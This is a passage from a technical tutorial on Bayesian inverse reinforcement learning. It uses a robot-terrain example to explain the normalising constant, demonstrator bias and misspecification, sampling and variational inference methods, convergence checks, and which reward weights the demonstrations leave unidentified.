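If a program left out Z and used only the numerator, the likelihood for three drives along route A would be exp(18w_A). An asphalt weight of 1 would be e¹⁸, or about 66 million, times as probable as a weight of 0. Nearly all the probability would fall on high asphalt weights. The grass weight doesn't appear in the numerator, so its distribution would stay flat, like mud's, and would not reflect the driver's avoidance of grass.

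The numerator is large whenever route A has a high reward, even if the weights give every other route a high reward too. Dividing by Z corrects for this, because weights that raise the reward of every route also raise Z.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, state this property as an invariance. Adding the same vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every route leaves the posterior unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of Z by exp(βw·φ₀), which cancels. If both routes in the example began with two more cells of asphalt, their asphalt counts would be 8 and 6, but the probability of route A would still be σ(2(w_A − w_G)). Without Z, the score for three drives would change from exp(18w_A) to exp(24w_A), so a longer shared driveway would count as stronger evidence that asphalt is good.

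The likelihood that Ellis and colleagues print has no Z:

P(D | w) ∝ Π exp(βw·E[φ(ξ)]).

Ellis and colleagues later divide by a sum over all the weight vectors, but this doesn't make up for the missing Z, because the sum is the same for every vector and Z is not. The formula also uses E[φ(ξ)], the feature count expected under w, instead of the count on the recorded drive. Taken literally, it would give the same posterior whether the driver had taken route A three times or route B three times. They also print the maximum entropy model with its constant, so the mistake may be in the write-up rather than the program. A program without Z would tend to produce an asphalt weight like their 1.000, but drives that took longer than necessary on the road could have the same effect. Anyone reimplementing the method should use the demonstrated counts and include Z.

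Ramachandran and Amir's derivation has a similar gap. They combine the denominators for the individual moves into one constant, which they say cancels because their algorithm needs only ratios of probabilities. But these denominators depend on the reward function, so they don't cancel when the algorithm compares two reward functions.

### Two meanings of β

Two formulas in this literature look alike but use β differently:

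reliability: exp(βw·φ) / Z(βw)

number of demonstrations: exp(βw·φ) / Z(w)^β

In the first form, β multiplies the weights everywhere and describes how reliably the driver picks the better route. The second form is the β = 1 likelihood raised to the power β, so β = 3 has the same effect as three identical drives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the second form as an approximation. They compute the average feature counts that the designer's written reward function would produce, then proceed as if they had received β demonstrations with those counts.

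For one drive along route A with β = 3, the first formula gives σ(6(w_A − w_G)) and the second gives σ(2(w_A − w_G))³. If the two terrains are equally good, these equal ½ and ⅛. Grass's posterior mean is −1.12 under the first formula and −1.31 under the second. The gap between these means widens as β grows. One drive along route A by a perfectly reliable driver shows that grass is no better than asphalt, but not how much worse it is, so the mean stays near −1.12. A hundred drives by a driver with ordinary reliability lower the mean to −1.85, close to the bottom of the grid.

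Ellis and colleagues restrict β to values from 0 to 1 and describe 1 as optimal behaviour, but in the maximum entropy model β = 1 is well short of optimal. If asphalt is better than grass by 1 per cell, a driver with β = 1 takes route B 12% of the time. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, treat perfect rationality as the limit where β goes to infinity.

The size of β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the weights and the map. Doubling β and halving all the weights leaves the likelihood unchanged, so drives alone can't determine both. Halving the side of each cell doubles the feature counts, to 12 cells of asphalt on one route and 8 of asphalt and 4 of grass on the other. With β still at 1, the program would then treat the same driver as twice as reliable. Halving β or the range of the weights corrects for this.

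Occasional mistakes can be useful because their frequency shows how much the driver minds them. Someone who drives across the grass one time in eight probably dislikes it less than someone who never does. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems an observer can learn the reward completely from a driver who makes random errors, but nothing about it from a perfect driver.

### When the driver is biased

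The parameter β allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Suppose the driver has no preference between asphalt and grass and takes route A out of habit. More data then strengthen the wrong conclusion, with the posterior probability of equal weights for the two terrains falling from 9% after three drives to 0.1% after ten.

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in a simulated taxi problem. Their driver navigates by way of familiar places, as a person might reach a landmark by first driving to work. Up to five cells of a small grid carry no penalty for entry, and the program has to infer which. After five drives, standard Bayesian IRL gave the true reward a probability below 0.03. A version that allowed for habitual sub-routes, without being told which ones the driver used, gave it 0.55. The standard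 method's probability for the true reward fell as the number of drives increased.

Chan and colleagues tested a wider range of biases on simulated people, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Each of their random test problems had three unknown rewards with four possible values each, or 64 combinations, as many as in the terrain example. They computed the posterior exactly, so errors in the computation can't explain the results. When the program assumed that a biased person was only making random mistakes, its posterior could be worse than the prior. Assuming the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength, was often much better.

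A demonstrator's bias can make the reward easier to infer if the learner knows about it. Chan and colleagues simulated a motorway merge in which the driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead under four possible reward functions. The driver who planned 7 steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, and a program that knew the planning horizon gained only 0.004 in information about the reward. It gained 0.696 from the driver who planned 3 steps ahead. Full knowledge would be 1.39. To gain this advantage, the program has to know how short-sighted the driver is, and nobody has measured this for the people who drive these robots.

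How accurate the driver model needs to be is a matter of dispute. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one, both for methods that return a single best-fitting reward. When actions are continuous, a driver can be as close to the assumed model as one likes in every situation and still lead the program to a wildly wrong reward. The proof needs a contrived driver, whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. Under a further condition, they obtain a bound:

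expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the driver model.

Error in the driver model is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c as the weights change in any direction, a better driver model guarantees a smaller upper limit on the error in the inferred weights.

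Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred landing position became more accurate as the assumed model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards their actual behaviour. There was no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the inferred position.

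That reassurance doesn't apply to the mud weight, because the likelihood is flat in that direction and so has no curvature and no positive c. The likelihood is also flat when the asphalt and grass weights rise together, if all routes have the same length. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the data determine a unique reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inferences become faulty. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues' bound is consistent with this because it holds only under its curvature condition. An engineer who hasn't checked that condition has no guarantee that a roughly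 correct driver model gives roughly correct weights.

Some methods tolerate biased input. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, simulated a person who corrects a robot arm by moving only the worst point of its path, which violates their assumption of random Gaussian errors. Their method, which tracks uncertainty, still learned faster than one that keeps a single estimate. But both methods received the same biased corrections, so the test doesn't show how much the bias impaired learning.

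### When the driver had other routes in mind

Z sums over the routes the driver could have taken, and the program has to assume which routes those were. If the driver didn't know that route B existed, taking route A is no evidence about grass. A program that includes route B in the sum still assigns 91% probability to grass being worse after three drives.

The error can also make the program infer the opposite of the driver's preference. Suppose a locked gate closes route A, and the driver knows this but the program has no information about the gate. The driver prefers asphalt but takes route B three times, because the only other open route is C, with 2 cells of asphalt and 4 of grass. If the program compares route B only with route A, it treats these choices as evidence that the driver prefers grass. Its posterior is the mirror image of the correct one, with a mean of 0.31 for grass and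 −1.31 for asphalt. If the program also includes route C, route B falls in the middle, and the program makes the less dangerous error of assigning 94% probability to the two terrains being equally good.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied errors of this kind on simulated grids with lava. They measured regret, which is how much less reward a robot gets than one that knows the person's real options. In both cases below, the program's list included the best route but the person could not take it, as with the locked gate.

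| Program's list of routes | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Includes all the person's options | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| Misses some of the person's options | 2.06 | 24.73 |

The median regret was zero in both cases, so most errors did no harm, but a few caused large losses. Each case had only 24 trials, with randomly chosen lists of routes. The largest losses occurred when the person's choice was the worst route on the program's list, as route B is when the program compares it only with route A. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list. For a terrain map, that means including awkward routes as well as good ones, and marking closed gates and other barriers that the driver knew about.

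Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava altogether. The program assumed the person had rejected that route, and the robot's regret was 0.67. Robot drives have the same weakness if the operator thinks of the task as reaching the shed and the program also allows routes that stop elsewhere.

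### When near-copies count as separate evidence

Near-copies of a route can distort the posterior in two ways, depending on whether they are among the routes the driver rejected or among the recorded drives. Bobu and colleagues studied rejected routes by asking people online to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A second group had two additional paths on the right, both very similar to the original right-hand path. The maximum entropy model predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. People seem to have treated the three right-hand paths as nearly one option.

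If the map in the example has a second grassy route with the same feature counts as route B, the maximum entropy model raises the probability that grass is worse from 91% to 97%, even though the driver has done nothing new. Bobu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are, which would bring the figure back to 91%. The correction doesn't always help. When they pooled the demonstrations of all twelve people in the robot-arm test, it made the posterior depend more on which routes were sampled.

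Repeated drives cause a different error. A driver who decides once to stay on the road and then follows their own tyre tracks has made one choice, even if the robot records three drives. The correct likelihood is then σ(2(w_A − w_G)), not its cube. The difference is considerable:

| | Counted as one choice | Counted as three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mean grass weight | −1.07 | −1.31 |
| Normalised entropy of the grass weight | 0.90 | 0.78 |
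| Probability that grass is no worse than asphalt | 30% | 9% |

A simple remedy is to raise the likelihood of each drive to a power below 1, which is the second use of β. If three drives repeat the same decision, a power of ⅓ per drive restores the likelihood of a single decision. In practice, choosing the power requires judging how independent the drives were. Drives by different people, or between different start and end points, should have a power closer to 1 than repeats of the same trip on the same afternoon.

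## Computing the posterior

To find the likelihood of a set of weights, a program has to solve a planning problem to predict how a driver with those weights would behave. Methods for computing the posterior differ mainly in how often they solve this problem and what they give up to avoid solving it.

### Evaluating every weight vector

On a small grid of weights, a program can evaluate every vector, as Ellis and colleagues do. With the maximum entropy model, the steps are:

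1. For each weight vector w, compute the log-likelihood of each drive, βw·φ(ξ) − log Z(βw).
2. Add up the log-likelihoods of all the drives and add the logarithm of the prior.
3. Subtract the largest total from every total, exponentiate, and divide by the sum.
4. Sum over the vectors to get the marginal of each terrain's weight.

With the weight vector (1, 0, 0), route A has a reward of 6 and log Z is log(e⁶ + e⁴) = 6.127. Each of the three drives along route A therefore has a log-likelihood of −0.127, and the three together have −0.381, which is a likelihood of 0.683. The same calculation for all 64 vectors gives likelihoods that sum to 21.77, so this vector has a posterior probability of 0.683/21.77 = 0.031. The three vectors that differ from it only in the mud weight each have the same probability.

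On a real map, the program can compute Z by working backwards from the goal, without listing the routes. Let Z_k(s) be the sum over all routes that reach the goal from cell s in at most k moves. It equals 1 at the goal, and elsewhere

Z_k(s) = Σ exp(βw·φ(s′)) Z_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the neighbouring cells s′. The limit on the number of moves matters. With four moves per cell, β = 1 and a weight of −1 everywhere, each extra move multiplies the number of routes by nearly 4 and the contribution of each by only 0.37, so without a limit the sum would grow forever. The program should also store logarithms, because exp(−800), the contribution of a 400-cell route at −2 per cell, is too small for ordinary double-precision numbers.

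If one evaluation takes a tenth of a second, evaluating all 64 weight vectors takes 6 seconds. With ten features, evaluating every vector takes 29 hours if each weight has four possible values, and over 30 years if each has ten. The evaluations are independent, so 32 processor cores would cut the 29 hours to under an hour. The program can also skip features that are absent from a site. For example, the mud weight doesn't affect Z at a site without mud, so 16 evaluations are enough for all 64 vectors.

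Scoring the drives against a fixed sample of routes removes planning from the loop, but the posterior then depends on the sample. With 1,000 sampled routes, the million or so vectors for ten features need about ten billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can finish in about a minute.

### PolicyWalk

When there are too many vectors to evaluate, a program can sample them by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). This is a random walk that, in the long run, visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir designed a version called PolicyWalk, which works as follows:

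1. Start at a random point on a grid with spacing δ and find the best policy for those rewards.
2. Pick a neighbouring grid point at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed rewards. If no other action does better in any state, the current policy is still optimal.
4. If some action does better, find the new best policy by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions. Start from the current policy, which is usually close to the new one.
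5. Move to the proposed point with probability min(1, P(new)/P(old)), where P is the posterior probability. Otherwise stay and count the current point again.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 and treats the points it visits as samples. Step 3 takes little computation because a fixed policy has fixed expected feature counts, so its value under new weights is the new weights times the old counts. Step 5 uses only a ratio, so the program doesn't have to compute the constant P(D).

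Suppose the walk in the example is at an asphalt weight of 1 and a grass weight of 0. A proposal to lower the grass weight to −1 raises the likelihood from 0.683 to 0.947, so the walk always accepts it. A proposal to raise the grass weight to 1 lowers the likelihood to 0.125, and the walk accepts it 18% of the time. Changing only the mud weight leaves the likelihood unchanged, so with a uniform prior the walk accepts any such proposal if the new weight is within the range.

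This makes the sampler slow to explore the mud weight when the grid is fine. With a spacing of 0.01 and three weights, a third of the proposals change the mud weight, so after 1,000 steps it has typically moved by only 0.01 × √333 ≈ 0.18. A histogram of those samples would show a narrow peak near the starting point, which could be mistaken for evidence that the drives determine the mud weight. Exploring the whole range from −2 to 1 takes roughly 300² = 90,000 changes to the mud weight, or 270,000 steps.

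For a uniform prior and N states, each with its own reward, Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk gets within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps, provided that the largest possible reward R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They argue that this condition is not really a restriction, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. However, rescaling the rewards changes the likelihood unless the confidence parameter α changes too. If α stays fixed while the rewards shrink, the modeled driver behaves more randomly as the map grows.

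The constant hidden in the O notation is also enormous. The number of steps in the proof includes the factor exp(4αN·R_max/(1 − γ)). With α = 1, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1/N, this is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. If R_max stays at 1 on a map of 100 states, the factor is e⁴⁰⁰⁰. The proof leaves out the likelihood's denominators, although a similar bound holds with them included. So an engineer can't use the theorem to decide how long to run the program.

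The practical evidence is more encouraging. Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated demonstrators that were good but not optimal. Its average reward estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies also performed substantially better. On a 16-state problem, a scatter plot of its samples closely resembled a scatter plot of the reward functions that had produced the same behaviour.

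### Keeping only the most probable weights

Finding only the single most probable set of weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, takes much less computation. Choi and Kim do this by gradient ascent on the posterior in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Each policy is optimal for a region of reward functions defined by linear inequalities. Their program stores each policy with its region and reuses the stored result when a step lands in a region already visited. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast.

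Choi and Kim also argue that the MAP estimate is better than the posterior mean. They give an example with five states in a row, where the best action is the same in every state. Although the demonstrations show that action everywhere and the prior is centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean takes a different action at one end of the row, while the optimal policy for the MAP estimate takes the right one. However, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss over the posterior. The two results are compatible, because a policy can be the best compromise among many possible reward functions without matching the demonstrations exactly.

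The experiments favour MAP less clearly than Choi and Kim claim. They say that MAP was consistently better than the PolicyWalk mean in both weights and policy on grids of 576 and 1,024 cells with 36 to 256 weights. Their results with a Gaussian prior support this, but with a uniform prior MAP had the larger weight error in all four comparisons and the worse policy in one. They report no PolicyWalk results for 576 or 1,024 weights. In a simulated car race with 3,150 states and five features, a driver who liked speed reached the goal in 20 steps, the MAP policy in 25 and the posterior-mean policy in 33.

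The MAP estimate discards the most important information about unseen terrain, which is how uncertain its weight is. In the running example, the most probable weights are 1 for asphalt and −2 for grass, but this pair has only 18% of the posterior probability. All four mud weights are equally probable, so gradient ascent with a uniform prior leaves mud at its starting weight. The maximum entropy method does the same because, as Choi and Kim show, it is MAP estimation with a uniform prior.

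### Planning on a smaller map

If each planning problem takes too long to solve, an engineer can reduce the number of states. Okal and Arras (2016), in *Practical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation*, replace the grid with a controller graph. Its points are a sample of the robot's possible states, and its edges are short movements the robot's controllers can carry out. This also removes impossible moves, such as a car driving sideways.

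The program starts with points from the demonstrations, or with random ones, and adds more near the existing points. To decide where, it considers how much the estimated values vary within a region and whether the current best policy passes through it. Fewer than 150 points could represent an area for which a grid of 10 cm cells would need 10,000. (Okal and Arras give the area as 10 m², but 10,000 such cells cover 10 by 10 metres.)

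They combined the graph with a likelihood that compares drives with sampled routes, and tested it in simulation and on a real robot. The robot learned five ways of moving through a busy airport, including polite and rude driving and merging with a flow of people. These tests show that the robot can learn useful behaviour from a small graph, but not that the posterior has the right width. A graph for terrain would also need the feature counts along each edge. If it recorded only the terrain at the points, the planner could miss a strip of mud between them.

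### Fitting an approximate distribution

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The programmer picks a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and the program looks for the member closest to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach in a method called AVRIL. One neural network gives the mean and variance of the reward in each situation, and another gives Q-values. The program trains both together to maximise

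fit to the demonstrations − distance from the prior + λ × consistency between rewards and Q-values.

The last term replaces repeated planning. It favors solutions in which the rewards implied by the Q-values are probable under the reward distribution, and λ sets its strength.

AVRIL can handle problems that are far too difficult for PolicyWalk. Chan and van der Schaar used it to imitate doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics in intensive-care records, where it was more accurate than the other imitation methods. It also performed as well as the demonstrator in three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a spacecraft. In a small grid world, its uncertainty was highest in places that the demonstrator rarely visited, which seems to be what an engineer would want for mud that never appeared in the demonstrations.

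However, AVRIL's estimate of the uncertainty is unreliable. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared AVRIL with accurate sampling on a nine-cell grid with one dangerous cell. Some of AVRIL's distributions were much too narrow, and it assigned very low probability to the true rewards of the goal and the dangerous cell. AVRIL uses only one set of Q-values, so it ignores uncertainty about them.

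AVRIL also rated the dangerous cell no worse than most others. The demonstrator never entered that cell, and the standard version of AVRIL has no model of where the available moves lead, so it can't account for the fact that the demonstrator could have entered the cell and chose not to. It would likewise treat a terrain feature that the demonstrator avoided like an unseen one. Giving AVRIL a model of the grid fixed this error.

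### Sampling values instead of rewards

Bajgar and colleagues' own method, ValueWalk, reverses the usual calculation. Finding the Q-values for given rewards requires planning, but finding the rewards for given Q-values takes only one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state).

ValueWalk therefore proposes Q-values and computes the rewards that they imply. It uses the Q-values for the likelihood and the rewards for the prior, which makes the gradient of the posterior easy to compute. ValueWalk uses this gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that makes long moves towards probable regions instead of small random steps.

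The table gives the time in seconds per effective sample, meaning the equivalent of one independent draw from the posterior.

| Method | 9 cells | 36 cells | 144 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

PolicyWalk would need almost three days to produce 1,000 effective samples on the largest grid, and ValueWalk would need 13 minutes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo alone gives a 13-fold speedup, and sampling values gives a further 24-fold speedup. ValueWalk is still slow on harder tasks. It took 2 to 19 hours on the three control tasks from the AVRIL experiments, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes, but ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to reach the demonstrator's level.

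ValueWalk doesn't suit terrain weights directly, because it needs as many rewards as values. A map of 144 cells with three terrains has only three free reward weights, and almost any random set of 144 values would imply different rewards for two grass cells. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same division in its experiments, using ValueWalk where every state has its own random reward and PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a structured environment. It also tests AVRIL, whose uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing new demonstrations.

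*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with variational inference. The method, QVIRL, fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the Q-values, including their correlations, and derives the reward distribution from it. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL compares the actions two at a time and replaces the maximum of each pair with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. It also approximates the likelihood with a formula.

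The result was tested on 100 random grids of 64 cells, each with five short demonstrations, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. A 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. ValueWalk's intervals did so 89% of the time, QVIRL's 90% and AVRIL's 52%, even though AVRIL's λ had been tuned on similar grids.

QVIRL was less accurate than ValueWalk about bad outcomes. When each method chose a policy for the worst 10% of cases under its own posterior, ValueWalk's policy scored 62 in those cases and QVIRL's scored 50, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal. This matters for planning cautiously around mud. QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from screen images, with scores close to those of a leading method that doesn't estimate uncertainty. But in continuous environments QVIRL fits the posterior only where it has data, so Bajgar and colleagues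 recommend adding journeys that the demonstrator didn't make. Like ValueWalk, QVIRL is designed for a flexible reward and would need changes to work with a few shared terrain weights.

### Dividing the work between processors

Gibbs sampling updates one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* applies it to demonstrations from several people with different preferences. The sampler alternates between assigning each demonstration to a group and updating each group's reward weights. On a grid of 100 cells with 16 features, it correctly sorted 20 demonstrations into two groups in 500 rounds, which took 134 seconds.

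Dividing the demonstrations among eight processors made a shorter run 4.8 times as fast, but grouping accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each processor adjusted the weights separately, and the program then merged two groups only if their weights agreed to within one millionth. Updating the weights on a single processor should fix this. With one driver, there are no groups to merge, and it is simpler to run a separate chain on each processor.

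Correct grouping also didn't guarantee correct weights. After scaling to unit length, the learned weights were on average 1.355 from the true ones, almost as far apart as two perpendicular vectors (1.414). Part of the error probably comes from colours missing from the grid. The demonstrations don't constrain the weights of those colours, so any single sample contains arbitrary values for them. An engineer should therefore look at the whole set of samples, not only the last one.

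### Which method to use

None of these comparisons used terrain weights on a full-sized navigation map, so the guide below is a judgement based on the computing requirements above. Where the program uses a grid, the guide assumes four possible values per weight.

| Reward | Map | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 6 weights | A planning problem takes a second or less | Evaluate every vector |
| About 7 to 10 weights | Any size, with a good sample of routes | Evaluate every vector against the sample |
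| More than 10 weights | A planning problem takes a second or less | MCMC over the weights, preferably Hamiltonian |
| A separate reward per cell | Up to a few hundred cells | ValueWalk |
| A neural network | Large or continuous | QVIRL, after a comparison with ValueWalk on a small map |

If planning takes much longer than a second, the engineer should first try larger cells or a controller graph. For most robots that learn from a few drives, evaluating every vector is the best choice because it has no random error and needs no convergence check. MAP estimation is useful for finding a starting point or testing the code, but not for estimating how uncertain the mud weight is.

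### Checks on the result

A program that samples should run several chains from widely separated starting points. If they have converged, they all give the same distribution. The usual measure is R̂, which compares the spread of all the chains together with the spread within each one:

R̂ ≈ √((W + B) / W),

where W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chains' means. Suppose one chain stays near a mud weight of 0.5 and another near −1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each looks certain by itself, but R̂ is about 14. In the nine-cell test, Bajgar and colleagues' ValueWalk samples had an R̂ of at most 1.01 for every reward.

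Stability over time is weaker evidence that a chain has converged. In the Gibbs sampling experiments, 300-round runs with several settings all ended with the same wrong grouping, and the program found the right one only in a longer run. Chains can also agree because they all started in the same region, so the starting points should be far apart.

The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean as precisely as the correlated samples do. If each sample has a correlation of 0.99 with the one before and the correlation fades geometrically, 10,000 samples have an effective size of only about 50. In the running example, the grass weight has a posterior standard deviation of 0.81, so the estimate of its mean would have a standard error of about 0.11. Estimates of rare bad cases need more samples, since 400 effective samples include only about 20 from the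 worst 5%.

The engineer can use unseen terrain, such as mud, to check the sampler. If the prior treats mud's weight as independent of the other terrains' weights, its marginal after the drives must equal its prior. A narrower marginal means that the chain hasn't run long enough or that the code contains an error. On a small map, the engineer can also compare the samples with the exact posterior, computed by evaluating every weight vector.

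The most complete test is to recover known weights in simulation. The program draws a set of weights from the prior, simulates drives by a person with those weights, and computes the posterior. Over many repetitions, the 90% intervals should contain the true weights about 90% of the time, or somewhat more on a coarse grid. With 100 repetitions, the random error in that percentage is about 3 points. A program that leaves out Z would fail this test.

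If this test succeeds, the computation is correct for a driver who behaves as the model assumes. The engineer can then simulate drivers who break the assumptions, for example by repeating one route out of habit, and measure how often the intervals still contain the true weights.

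## Finding the weights that the demonstrations leave open

After three drives along route A, the grass weight had a mean of −1.31 and the mud weight a mean of −0.50. Suppose the driver takes route A another 27 times. The likelihood becomes σ(2(w_A − w_G))³⁰, and the same calculation on the same grid gives these results:

| | Mean, 3 drives | Mean, 30 drives | Entropy, 3 drives | Entropy, 30 drives |
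|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Grass | −1.31 | −1.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Mud | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the thirty drives were independent choices, the probability that grass is no worse than asphalt falls from 9% to about two in a billion. The estimate of the mud weight doesn't change. An engineer can use the first two derivatives of the log-likelihood to identify, before anyone drives, which weights the demonstrations won't change.

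### The gradient and the curvature

For n drives with average feature counts φ̄, the maximum entropy model gives

log P(D | w) = nβw·φ̄ − n log Z(βw).

When the weights change, each route's term in Z changes by βφ(ξ) times its share of the sum, and that share is the route's probability. The derivative of log Z is therefore β times the expected feature counts, so

gradient = nβ(φ̄ − E_w[φ]).

This is the gradient from the maximum likelihood method, with the number of drives and the rationality parameter added.

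Differentiating again gives the curvature. The observed counts φ̄ don't depend on w, so only the expected counts contribute:

curvature = −nβ² Cov_w[φ].

Cov_w[φ] is the covariance matrix of the feature counts over all the routes the driver could have taken, with each route weighted by its probability. For routes A and B at equal weights, it is

| | Asphalt | Grass | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 1 | −1 | 0 |
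| Grass | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mud | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A direction v in the space of weights describes a change to one or more weights, such as raising asphalt and lowering grass by the same amount. If v·φ(ξ) has the same value c for every available route, moving the weights from w to w + tv multiplies every route's term by exp(βtc). This factor cancels when the model divides by Z, so the likelihood is constant in that direction. Increasing the number of drives n adds no information about the direction, because the likelihood of each drive is constant along it. In the example, the likelihood is constant when only the mud weight changes and when the asphalt and grass weights rise together.

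An engineer can compute the covariance from the map and a trial set of weights, without the recorded drives. The trial weights affect the size of the curvature but not which directions are flat, because every available route has some probability under any weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a broad class of problems with linear rewards, and show that two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in a flat direction.

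The drives provide information about a terrain's weight only if the routes differ in their counts for that terrain, however often the robot crossed it. Suppose both routes start with the same three muddy cells behind the gate, giving counts of (6, 0, 3) and (4, 2, 3). After thirty drives the robot has crossed 90 cells of mud, and the posterior for mud is still the prior. In the running example, asphalt and grass have the same entropy, although the robot crossed 180 cells of asphalt and no grass. This differs from Ellis and colleagues' description of their method as attaching more uncertainty to terrain that the demonstrator visits less.

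On a real map, a program can't list all the routes, but it can compute expected counts by planning. Raising the weight of terrain j by a small amount h changes the expected count of terrain i by about βh times the covariance of the two counts, so the program can estimate that covariance by dividing the change by βh. For three terrains, this takes four planning runs, one at the trial weights and one with each weight raised in turn.

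Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in directions that do have curvature, the squared error of the best-fitting weights falls in proportion to 1/n once there are enough drives. When each move has only one possible outcome and the driver fits the model, no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. They also show that the simple formulas must be used with care when the same command can lead to different cells, as when wheels slip, because the likelihood of the driver's moves then includes an extra term for luck and may have several peaks. (Their β is a temperature, the inverse of the β used here.)

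### Unseen features

Bayes' rule shows why an independent prior for mud never changes:

P(w_M | D) = P(w_M) × Σ P(D | w_A, w_G) P(w_A, w_G) / P(D) = P(w_M),

because the sum over asphalt and grass weights equals P(D).

If the prior correlates the mud and grass weights, as the one described earlier does, the mud marginal shifts with the grass marginal. The conditional distribution of the mud weight given the asphalt and grass weights stays fixed, so a program should compare that distribution with the same conditional under the prior when the weights are not independent under the prior.

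Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give the general version of this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even unlimited demonstrations from a driver who makes random errors do not constrain the rewards of unreachable moves at all. They note that if the robot later works where very different states are reachable, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases, which for a Bayesian method means the prior.

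### Avoided features

The driver never drove on grass, although it was available. This is strong evidence that grass is not better than asphalt, but weak evidence about how much worse it is. The table gives the likelihood of the drives for different gaps between the grass and asphalt weights.

| w_A − w_G | 3 drives | 30 drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.947 | 0.580 |
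| 3 | 0.993 | 0.928 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Thirty drives nearly rule out a gap of 1, but they barely distinguish a gap of 3 from one of 10. The likelihood keeps rising toward a ceiling as grass gets worse. It reaches half that ceiling at a gap of 0.67 after 3 drives, 1.88 after 30 and 3.03 after 300. Each tenfold increase in identical drives therefore raises the lower limit on the gap by only about 1.15.

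Because the drives set no upper limit on the gap, much of the apparent precision in the grass weight (mean −1.70, entropy 0.47) comes from the grid ending at −2.

The curvature formula shows the same weakness. If the true gap is 1, the driver crosses grass on 12% of drives, and thirty drives estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.28. If the true gap is 3, the driver crosses grass about once in 400 drives, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.8 for thirty drives. Even that understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the likelihood has a peak. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee likewise requires more drives where the curvature is smaller.

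Skalse and colleagues show that if a driver never makes mistakes, rewards in places the driver never visits can vary greatly, as long as they don't make a detour there worthwhile. The demonstrations again limit these rewards only from above.

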